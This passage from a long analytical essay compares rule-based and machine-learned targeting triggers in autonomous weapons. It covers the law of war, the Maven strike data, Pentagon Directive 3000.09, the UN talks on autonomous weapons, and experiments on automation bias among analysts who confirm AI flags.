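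That reply matters more for assigning blame than for the safety of the people under the drone. A weapon that never attacked civilians would do them no harm by complying without understanding. The practical worry about unfamiliar cases is the stronger part of Schieman's argument.

His argument also counts against written rules. A programmer can easily add "NOT civilian" to a rule, but the software then has to identify civilians, probably with a model. The law is also hard to turn into conditions. Article 57 requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions", so its application depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, a meaning that isn't obvious from the word. The red cross protects ambulances that display it, but in some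 campaigns against insurgents the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because insurgents had often used such vehicles to recover weapons.

A programmer would have to settle all of this in advance, along with how each law bears on the others. Schieman thus shows that it is hard to make either kind of trigger comply with the law of war. Rules are better only if a military can find conditions that are easy to measure and that civilians rarely meet, such as the emission of radar pulses.

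### What short rules leave out

The main complaint against rules is that they ignore context.

1. *Whether an attack is lawful depends on many details.* A man with a rifle may be a sentry, a shepherd guarding his flock or a guest at a wedding where people fire into the air.
2. *Nobody can write all the details down.* Schieman gives a homely example. He tells his small son not to hit people, but what he means is closer to "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and he struggles to say exactly when hitting is all right. Defenders of rules answer that a trigger need not settle every case. It can cover a few clear ones, such as a missile approaching a ship, and leave the rest to a person. This works well where a person is available. A drone whose link has been jammed can only hold fire, which protects civilians but makes the weapon less useful.
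3. *A learned trigger can weigh many details at once.* It can, but engineers don't fully control which ones it uses. The radar classifiers that recognised the grass were using context too. A model trained on one war might learn that men on motorbikes are fighters, since that was how fighters travelled there, and then flag every delivery rider in the next war. More varied examples help, but only with the coincidences that somebody has noticed.

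Learned triggers can use details that help on average. This is a good argument for using them to send alerts, because an analyst can catch a mistake, for example by seeing that a man on a motorbike is carrying bread. The argument is weaker when the model's output starts an attack, because a detail that helps on average may be misleading in a particular case.

### Counting the errors

Another argument for learned triggers sets the inside of the software aside and looks only at results.

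1. *What matters is how often a weapon attacks the wrong target.* This is mostly right, but people can plan around some errors better than others. If an army announces that it will fire on any vehicle using a certain road at night, a baker can stay off the road. (So can the enemy, which is one reason armies keep their rules secret.) The baker cannot avoid a mistake that depends on how his van looks to a neural network.
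2. *Testers can measure this for either kind of trigger.* Rare errors take a great many trials to measure. If a weapon attacks nothing wrongly in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless trials, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Replaying recorded video makes such numbers affordable. But the video has to resemble the place where the weapon will fight, and the enemy will do what it can to make the place look different.
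3. *Learned triggers make fewer errors.* This depends on the job. For finding trucks in drone video, no hand-written rule comes close to a learned detector. For recognising an air-defence radar by its pulses, stored values already work well, and a model might add little except new ways to fail.

The argument also depends on somebody doing the measuring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible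 AI. The office that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and "don't know" answers may later become "yes". Still, monitoring after deployment is needed to detect that a model has stopped working in a new place. Without it, the only measured error rate is the one from the test range.

### Opaque people

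Supporters of learned triggers also compare them with soldiers.

1. *Armies already trust soldiers whose reasoning nobody can inspect.* A soldier can explain why he fired, but he does so afterwards and may be mistaken about his own reasons. In some ways a model is easier to examine. Engineers can show it the same frame again with the spade removed and see whether the score falls, which nobody can do with a soldier's memory of a split second.
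2. *Soldiers make mistakes and break the law.* Arkin cited a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq that found some of them tolerant of abuse and torture. A machine has no anger or fear to distort its decision, and it can carry better sensors. Schieman answers that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, which machines had not achieved when he wrote.
3. *So opacity alone is no reason to forbid learned triggers.* This does follow. But the comparison leaves out scale. A soldier who mistakes a spade for a rifle makes one mistake, and the soldier beside him may stop him. If an army loads the same model onto 1,000 drones, all of them will tend to make that mistake, and none will correct another. A single software update can also repair all 1,000, provided that somebody finds out.

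A court can try a soldier and not a drone, which raises the separate matter of who answers for the error.

### A radar, a long tool and a surrender

The strength of these arguments depends on the situation. For example, a seeker like the Harpy's will reliably find a military radar beside a hospital, but its targeting does not factor in the hospital. The radar is a lawful target, but the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

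A written veto such as "no attack within 300 metres of a hospital on the no-strike list" helps, but it fails to protect a hospital that moved in last week and is not yet listed. A learned detector that looks for ambulances and red crescents could catch some of the missing hospitals. If the list covers 90 percent of hospitals and the detector recognises 90 percent of the others, only 1 percent have no protection. The real figure would be higher, because a clinic in an unmarked cellar is likely to escape both. For a drone that attacks radars, the sensible design is to use a rule to find the radar and let either kind of trigger call off the attack. No trigger can settle whether destroying a particular radar is worth the risk to patients nearby. An absolute veto avoids that question, but an enemy who learns of it can shield radars by placing them beside hospitals.

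When a drone films a man carrying a long object, a rule such as "person AND rifle AND inside the area" loses most of its advantage in predictability, because it depends on a model to distinguish a rifle from a shovel. A model that analyzes a minute of video may do better than one that analyzes a single frame, because digging looks different from standing guard. This is the strongest case for the argument from context. But carrying a rifle would not by itself make the man a lawful target, so either kind of trigger can justify a closer look at him but not an attack.

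Surrender is the hardest case. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A rule such as "hold fire if both hands are up and there is no weapon" would miss a man who waves a white shirt or a wounded man who cannot lift his arms. A model trained on many surrenders could recognise more of these cases, but video of surrenders is scarce and people under fire improvise their signals.

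Predictability also matters to the person a drone is targeting. If an army programs its drones to hold fire at a certain signal, it can publish that signal so that soldiers know to give it. It cannot publish the condition inside a neural network. In 2022, Ukraine's military published instructions for surrendering to its drones, which had human pilots at the time.

The best arrangement again combines the two, so that the weapon holds fire if either the published signal or the model's output indicates possible surrender. If killing a surrendering man is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter by mistake, the weapon should hold fire whenever the model estimates the chance of surrender at more than 10 percent. Fighters would sometimes fake the signal, and the army would lose some drones and targets. This arrangement works only if the weapon can still turn away, which a drone in the last second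 of its dive may not be able to do.

### Does better detection save civilians?

Much of the case for learned triggers rests on the idea that better detection means fewer civilian deaths. Spelled out, it has three premises.

1. *The software notices people and vehicles that analysts miss.* Sometimes it does, as with the shepherd whom Maven detected in under a second.
2. *Noticing more leads commanders to spare more civilians.* It does if the software shows them that a civilian is there. It can also show them something new to shoot at.
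3. *The number of strikes does not rise enough to cancel the gain.* Total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike. If detection lets a force strike twice as often, deaths per strike must fall by half just to keep the total where it was.

A raid in Syria shows how the second premise can fail. In October 2019 American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, says the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. His two friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon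 never released the results of a second review. Maven apparently detected a real vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, all three men would have lived if a less capable detector had missed it.

One incident cannot show what usually happens, so Shabibi compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
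|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the higher rate, and one or two very deadly strikes could account for all of them. To keep the total at 25, Maven would have had to reduce deaths per strike by 58 percent.

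The strike rules changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which freed commanders from much of the vetting that Obama had required for each strike. Looser rules would be expected to lead to more strikes and, if commanders accepted more risk, more deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table. A detector that found more targets could also produce this pattern, so we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed. The title of The Intercept's investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate but easy to misread as saying that the AI caused the deaths.

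Maven may have had little effect in either direction. Its early users in Somalia disconnected it, and the number of strikes it assisted is classified. Findings from Somalia also may not apply to other wars, since Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

The comparison is evidence against the claim that adding AI detection makes a campaign less deadly for civilians whatever else changes. It doesn't show whether deaths would have been even higher without Maven. Monthly figures would help a little. About nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules, so a rise that began in the spring of 2017 would suggest the rules were responsible, while a jump after December would point more towards Maven. The best test would compare strikes that used Maven's detections with similar strikes in the same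 months that did not, but only the US military has those records.

### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans two groups of autonomous weapons and restricts all the others. The first group is unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC has described since 2021 as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second is weapons that directly target people. The ICRC repeated its call for both bans in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

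Neither the ban on targeting people nor the ban on unpredictable weapons mentions how the trigger was made. A weapon that follows a written rule to target men with rifles would break the first ban, just as one that uses a neural network to target them would. The ban on unpredictable weapons would in practice restrict learned triggers more, because nobody can explain them by pointing to a condition. But it could also cover a rule-based weapon that crews launch over a wide area without knowing what is there, since its effects depend on what it happens to find. A treaty would need some kind of test for the word "sufficiently" in that ban.

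### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself, so the directive does not put a person in charge of each attack. However, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The research service's reading fits the text better, because the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input.

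Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Several groups of weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input.

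These requirements apply to both rules and learned triggers, so the directive regulates weapons mainly by what they do. It adds a few duties for weapons with "AI capabilities", such as robustness tests. It also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is easier with a page of rules than with a set of weights.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It asks developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and has a senior official oversee work on minimum thresholds. It counts an attack as unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, or if it causes unacceptable collateral damage. Read literally, this definition may not cover a commander who deliberately attacks a farmer because a flag convinced him that the man was a fighter.

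The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this exclusion is out of date and that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The proposal has some merit because, in Barisha, the detection and the decision to attack both came before any weapon was on its way.

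The current text dates from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. No new version had become public by 5 December 2026. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so the committees may learn of a change before the public does.

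In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems, and warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. In June a Senate draft of the annual defence bill would have forbidden the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it did not define those levels.

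### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Its draft of late 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would forbid using such weapons to attack civilians and would have states refrain from acquiring any that they cannot use in line with the law of war. These provisions regulate weapons by their effects, so they apply in the same way whether a person wrote the trigger or a model learned it.

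The definition could still matter for simple rules. Early in 2026 the chair restored "identify", so that the draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records concerns that this would narrow the definition, and the chair added a paragraph to address them. The concerns are understandable, because a weapon that attacks any source of heat arguably identifies nothing, and a treaty that left it out would miss one of the crudest and most dangerous triggers.

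The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its wording on human involvement became "control and human judgment", which states could accept partly because they had not agreed on what it required. Greece said that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon at every phase of its use, according to another United Nations transcript.

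The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The 128 member states agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible.

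Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It pointed out that 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. A majority can pass a resolution over objections in the General Assembly, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block whatever the experts propose in 2028.

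## What analysts do when they confirm a flag

The UN experts' phrase "control and human judgment" doesn't specify what the human has to do. In most targeting software today, that judgment means confirming a flag. An analyst may investigate the object on the screen or only approve the software's proposal, and the record will show a confirmation either way.

### Checking and approving

Suppose software flags a pickup as a "truck with a mounted gun". An analyst who checks this independently goes back to the video to look for the gun, which may turn out to be a length of pipe. The analyst also traces the truck to where it started and finds out whether any other source reports fighters there. An analyst who only approves the software's proposal sees a box, a label, a score of 0.91 and perhaps a suggested weapon for a strike, notices nothing wrong and clicks "accept".

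An independent check needs evidence other than the flag. An analyst who has only the blurred frame that the model scored is likely to make the same mistake as the model, much as a similar model would. A flag can also hide evidence. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's team had to choose whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

The check also takes skill, such as knowing what a mounted gun looks like from above and what farmers in the area do at night. The analyst also needs the power to refuse a flag, and a "reject" button alone doesn't provide it. If accepting a flag takes one click but refusing it means writing an explanation to a commander who is waiting for targets, analysts will accept many doubtful flags.

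Time is the easiest requirement to put a number on. An analyst who receives 250 flags in a twelve-hour shift has 720 minutes for them, or just under three minutes each with no breaks. That is enough to watch a short clip twice, but not to trace a truck through a day of video or ask another unit what it knows. (Some reported review times, such as those for Israel's Lavender system, are far shorter.)

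When most flags are wrong, even a careful check can leave most of the confirmed ones wrong. The invented model flagged 90 fighters and 999 other people, a precision of 8 percent. If analysts keep 90 percent of the right flags and reject 80 percent of the wrong ones, they pass on 81 fighters and about 200 others, which raises precision to only 29 percent. To reach 90 percent precision while keeping the same 81 fighters, they would have to reject more than 99 percent of the wrong flags.

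Confirmation also does nothing about misses. An analyst who only reviews flags never sees the truck that the software overlooked.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three allied airmen in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an error in an automated aid and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

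Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues) gives the more everyday example of Army operators who turn down the highly reliable automatic landing on the Shadow drone and land it by hand, which involves a complicated checklist and more chances for error.

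Automation bias can also lead people to miss things that trigger no alert. An analyst who comes to rely on flags may stop watching the rest of the video. We know less about this kind of error because experiments usually test how people respond to advice.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest in theme to a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings in turn, each for about two thirds of a second. Four showed a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were.

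A robot then gave its opinion. It agreed with the participant in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, at random, although participants did not know this. They answered the question again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

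| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right in the end when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

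The last figure is worse than chance. There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed, it was right only if the participant was wrong. Someone who was right 65 percent of the time and always switched when the robot disagreed would therefore end up right 35 percent of the time in those cases. Accuracy fell less over the whole task because people nearly always kept their answers when the robot agreed.

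In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. The second compared a talking humanoid, a talking machine and a machine that displayed its answers in a text box. When the text box disagreed with them, people changed their identifications 65.1 percent of the time, only slightly less often than for the humanoid (67.9 percent). Targeting software looks much more like the text box than like a robot with a face. On a five-point scale, participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9.

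These results are good evidence that unsure people give way easily, but weaker evidence about analysts. Once the symbol disappeared, participants could rely only on memory, and their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100. An analyst can usually rewind the video. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It was realistic in one respect, though, since participants never learned whether they had been right. Analysts often don't either, and without that feedback it is hard to discover that a machine is unreliable.

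Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". This is mildly reassuring because it means bad advice to attack may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn used a task in which people could check the advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

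In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more.

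That is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers to follow an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got every practice round wrong.

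In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the algorithm's advice.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). The totals include rounds in which the advice was right, which lowers these rates. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for wrong-advice rounds alone. If we assume that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), we can also estimate them for only the rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer.

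| Share of rounds in which people followed wrong advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Out of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Out of rounds where wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The last row is closest to what most people would call automation bias. The true figure for cadets is probably somewhat higher than 10 percent, because they practiced without a time limit and their first answers were likely less accurate under pressure.

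Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public showed algorithm aversion at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 percent. The rate counts every round in which the advice was right and the person didn't switch, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer. About half of all advice was right, so 45 percent of all rounds is about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice.

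If we apply the practice scores again, the cadets accepted very roughly half of the corrections they needed, and the public accepted about a fifth. The counts are small, but they suggest the cadets may have been both harder to mislead and easier to correct.

The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI and military decisions. But they took the test three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used chatbots. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, and more of them were men. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. It could still come from the kind of person who gets into West Point, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training caused it.

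### Why the studies differ

The studies' results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the machine disagreed. When all the results are counted in roughly the same way, the rates are 58 percent for the students, 35 percent for the public sample and 10 percent for the cadets. Counting this way closes about half of the gap between the students and the public sample, but very little of the gap between the students and the cadets.

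The tasks explain some of the remaining difference. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's students had to rely on memory. An analyst looking at a clear video of a tank is more like the cadets, and one looking at five grey pixels that may be a rifle is more like the students.

Motivation and experience probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments in other fields and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used crowdsourced workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

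This is only partly encouraging for the military, because experts in an experiment can usually take the time the task needs. An analyst with 250 flags to clear has some of the same reasons to hurry as a crowdsourced worker.

### Serving drone operators

Wilson and colleagues, at a US Army laboratory, tested 22 operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. Each flew a one-hour mission in an Army simulator. Their main job was to search for an important target in a busy civilian area. A target-identification system also alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each one before the alert disappeared. The system was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest.

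The two groups did not differ on either of the study's main trust questionnaires. On a separate question, operators with the better system were more inclined to believe it over themselves when they were unsure. The most tired operators trusted the better system more, and the worse one less, than their fresher colleagues did. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people are less willing to put effort into supervising a machine that keeps failing.

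The study split 22 people between two systems and three levels of tiredness, which left fewer than four per group on average, so the result about fatigue could easily be chance. The pandemic had kept it from reaching the planned 34 participants. Nearly everyone took part in the evening after working more than twelve hours, which is at least realistic.

The published results, from 2021, cover how far operators trusted the system but not how many false alerts they confirmed, which would be the most useful figure for judging confirmation. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and more experienced officers. Until someone does, we have to judge serving analysts largely from accounts of their work.

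### "Accept, accept, accept"

The best-known account, from Manson's reporting on Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. According to GZERO Media, he could see little of why the machine had flagged them. Kraus quotes a similar passage from Manson's book, in which an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in a "rapid staccato".

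Taken at face value, this is approval with little checking, but it is one person's description and omits how long he spent on each target and how many were wrong. He may have been accepting objects for further study, which other people would examine before any strike. That would be reasonable if the later reviewers looked at the evidence afresh, but the targets may have gone unchecked if those reviewers took his click as proof that someone had already done so.

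Officials reply that people remain in charge. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). But a commander can make every final decision and still depend on a label that nobody examined. Manson made a similar point to Bateman, arguing that the promise of a human decision is not enough without knowing how short the decision had become and whether people would second-guess the machine or themselves.

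Her reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives some idea of how the work had changed. She told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points where people took part in a decision cycle that could end in an attack. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

Some of the steps that software removed were drudgery. According to Lyngaas, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. That would be a poor way to design a safety check, but each transfer gave someone a chance to notice something odd about the target. A faster process needs deliberate checks to replace those chances.

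The number of targets does not by itself show that reviews are hasty. On its busiest day of helping Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed on 267 possible targets, according to Kraus. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps had a staff of only twenty for its targeting work with Maven, and that their performance was comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If five of the twenty divided those 267 targets among themselves over a twelve-hour shift, each target could get more than 13 minutes of one person's time.

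But that counts only the targets that reviewers accepted. If they rejected nine flags for every one they accepted, the time falls to about 80 seconds per flag. Maven can now process thousands of targets a day, so the number of reviewers, which the public doesn't know, matters a great deal.

Manson wants the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The software should make this fairly easy, because it tags its data and lets people trace what happened. Typical figures would reveal little to an enemy and would be much better evidence than a general assurance that humans decide. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

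### Making the check stronger

One remedy is to have analysts judge the video before they see the flag. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to think before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI.

The study's results show why this may not be enough. Every participant gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. The first judgment would be more useful if the software saved it and the analyst couldn't simply replace it. Any disagreement could then go to someone with another source of evidence, such as a second camera angle or the truck's earlier movements.

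Analysts also need flags to know where to look, since they can't watch all the video. The software could show them the flagged clip but hide the box, label and score. But if every clip has a flag behind it, analysts will soon realize this, so the software would have to mix in ordinary clips. With equal numbers of each, the analyst with 250 flags would have 500 clips to watch and under a minute and a half for each. This method is probably worth the extra time only for flags that may lead to an attack. It would be a bad idea for urgent warnings, such as an alert that a shepherd has just walked into the target area.

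A second analyst, like a second model, can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether they make the same mistakes as the first. If each analyst lets 30 percent of wrong flags through and their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 9 percent. If they both misidentify the same shovels, the figure stays at 30 percent. The second analyst should therefore work from different evidence where possible and should not see the first one's answer. Correct flags also have to pass two reviews, so more of them will be rejected.

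The third remedy is to plant errors. Supervisors slip flags they know to be wrong into an analyst's queue and count how many the analyst rejects. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. If an analyst rejects 40 of 50 planted errors over a few weeks, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, give or take about 11 points. That is precise enough to tell whether an analyst is checking flags or confirming them without review.

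Planted errors become more useful as the software improves, because they give analysts a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. At 99 percent precision, a shift of 250 flags contains only two or three wrong ones, so it is hard to stay alert for them.

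The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, because almost any analyst would reject a clip of a cloud labelled as a school bus. The system must also remove every planted flag before it can reach anyone who might act on it, and failing to remove one is a serious risk in software connected to weapons. Running the tests on recorded video during training would be safer, but analysts who know they are in training may check more carefully than usual.

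### Reading a rule and reading a score

When the roadside-bomb rule flags somebody, the analyst can see that it did so because a vehicle stopped on the road for more than ten minutes at night and a person dug. The analyst can check each of these conditions, and can reject the flag if the person "digging" turns out to be a man changing a tyre. A learned trigger may give only a score, such as 0.82, so the analyst has to work out what the model might have responded to.

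A readable rule creates a risk that the analyst will check its conditions and stop there. The farmer clearing his irrigation channel after dark meets all four conditions. An analyst who checks only those confirms that the software applied the rule correctly but learns nothing new about whether the man is planting a bomb.

Giving reasons for a flag can also make a mistaken one more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs got people to verify the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A four-part rule may carry this risk because it is fairly simple and sounds like a one-sided argument for the flag.

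A score is easier to judge with a record, such as "flags like this one have been right 60 times in 100 in this valley". In the survey, West Point cadets seemed able to use this kind of information. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. In the matched public sample, the two rates were nearly equal (11.7 and 11.4 percent). A record helps an analyst decide how suspicious to be of flags in general, but it can't show which 40 of the 100 are wrong.

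Researchers could easily test rules against scores directly. They could give two groups of analysts the same clips and the same wrong flags, show one group the conditions and the other a score, and count how many wrong flags each group accepted. The rule would probably help analysts reject the wrong flag on the man with the tyre but do little to help them reject the one on the farmer. To protect the farmer, the screen could require the analyst to enter the most likely innocent explanation and the evidence against it. That is easier with a rule, because an analyst who reads the four conditions can start to think of who else digs beside a road at night.

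## From matching a pattern to singling out a person

An analyst can watch the video to check whether a man beside a road is digging. It is much harder to check whether he belongs to an armed group, because membership is not visible. Some software looks for a particular person whom an army already knows, by comparing a face, a phone or a way of walking with a stored sample. Other software scores strangers, using their calls, journeys and contacts to infer which of them are probably fighters.

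### Recognising a known man

A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for a stored photograph. If the two lists are close enough, it reports a match. Gait recognition does much the same with the length and rhythm of a person's steps. A phone is easier to recognise because its SIM card has a unique number. Engineers can test these methods properly because they can check who is in each test picture.

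Systems that single out a person can still pick the wrong one. If a face matcher wrongly matched one stranger in 100,000, a search for one man among Gaza's roughly two million people could produce about 20 wrong matches. Three Israeli intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that Israel uses face recognition in Gaza, according to Ynetnews. Analysts can also track the right phone number but attribute it to the wrong person. *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis* (Yee, 2024) quotes an American whistleblower who had seen analysts attribute phones to the wrong people for months or years, until they realised that "it was his mother's phone the whole time".

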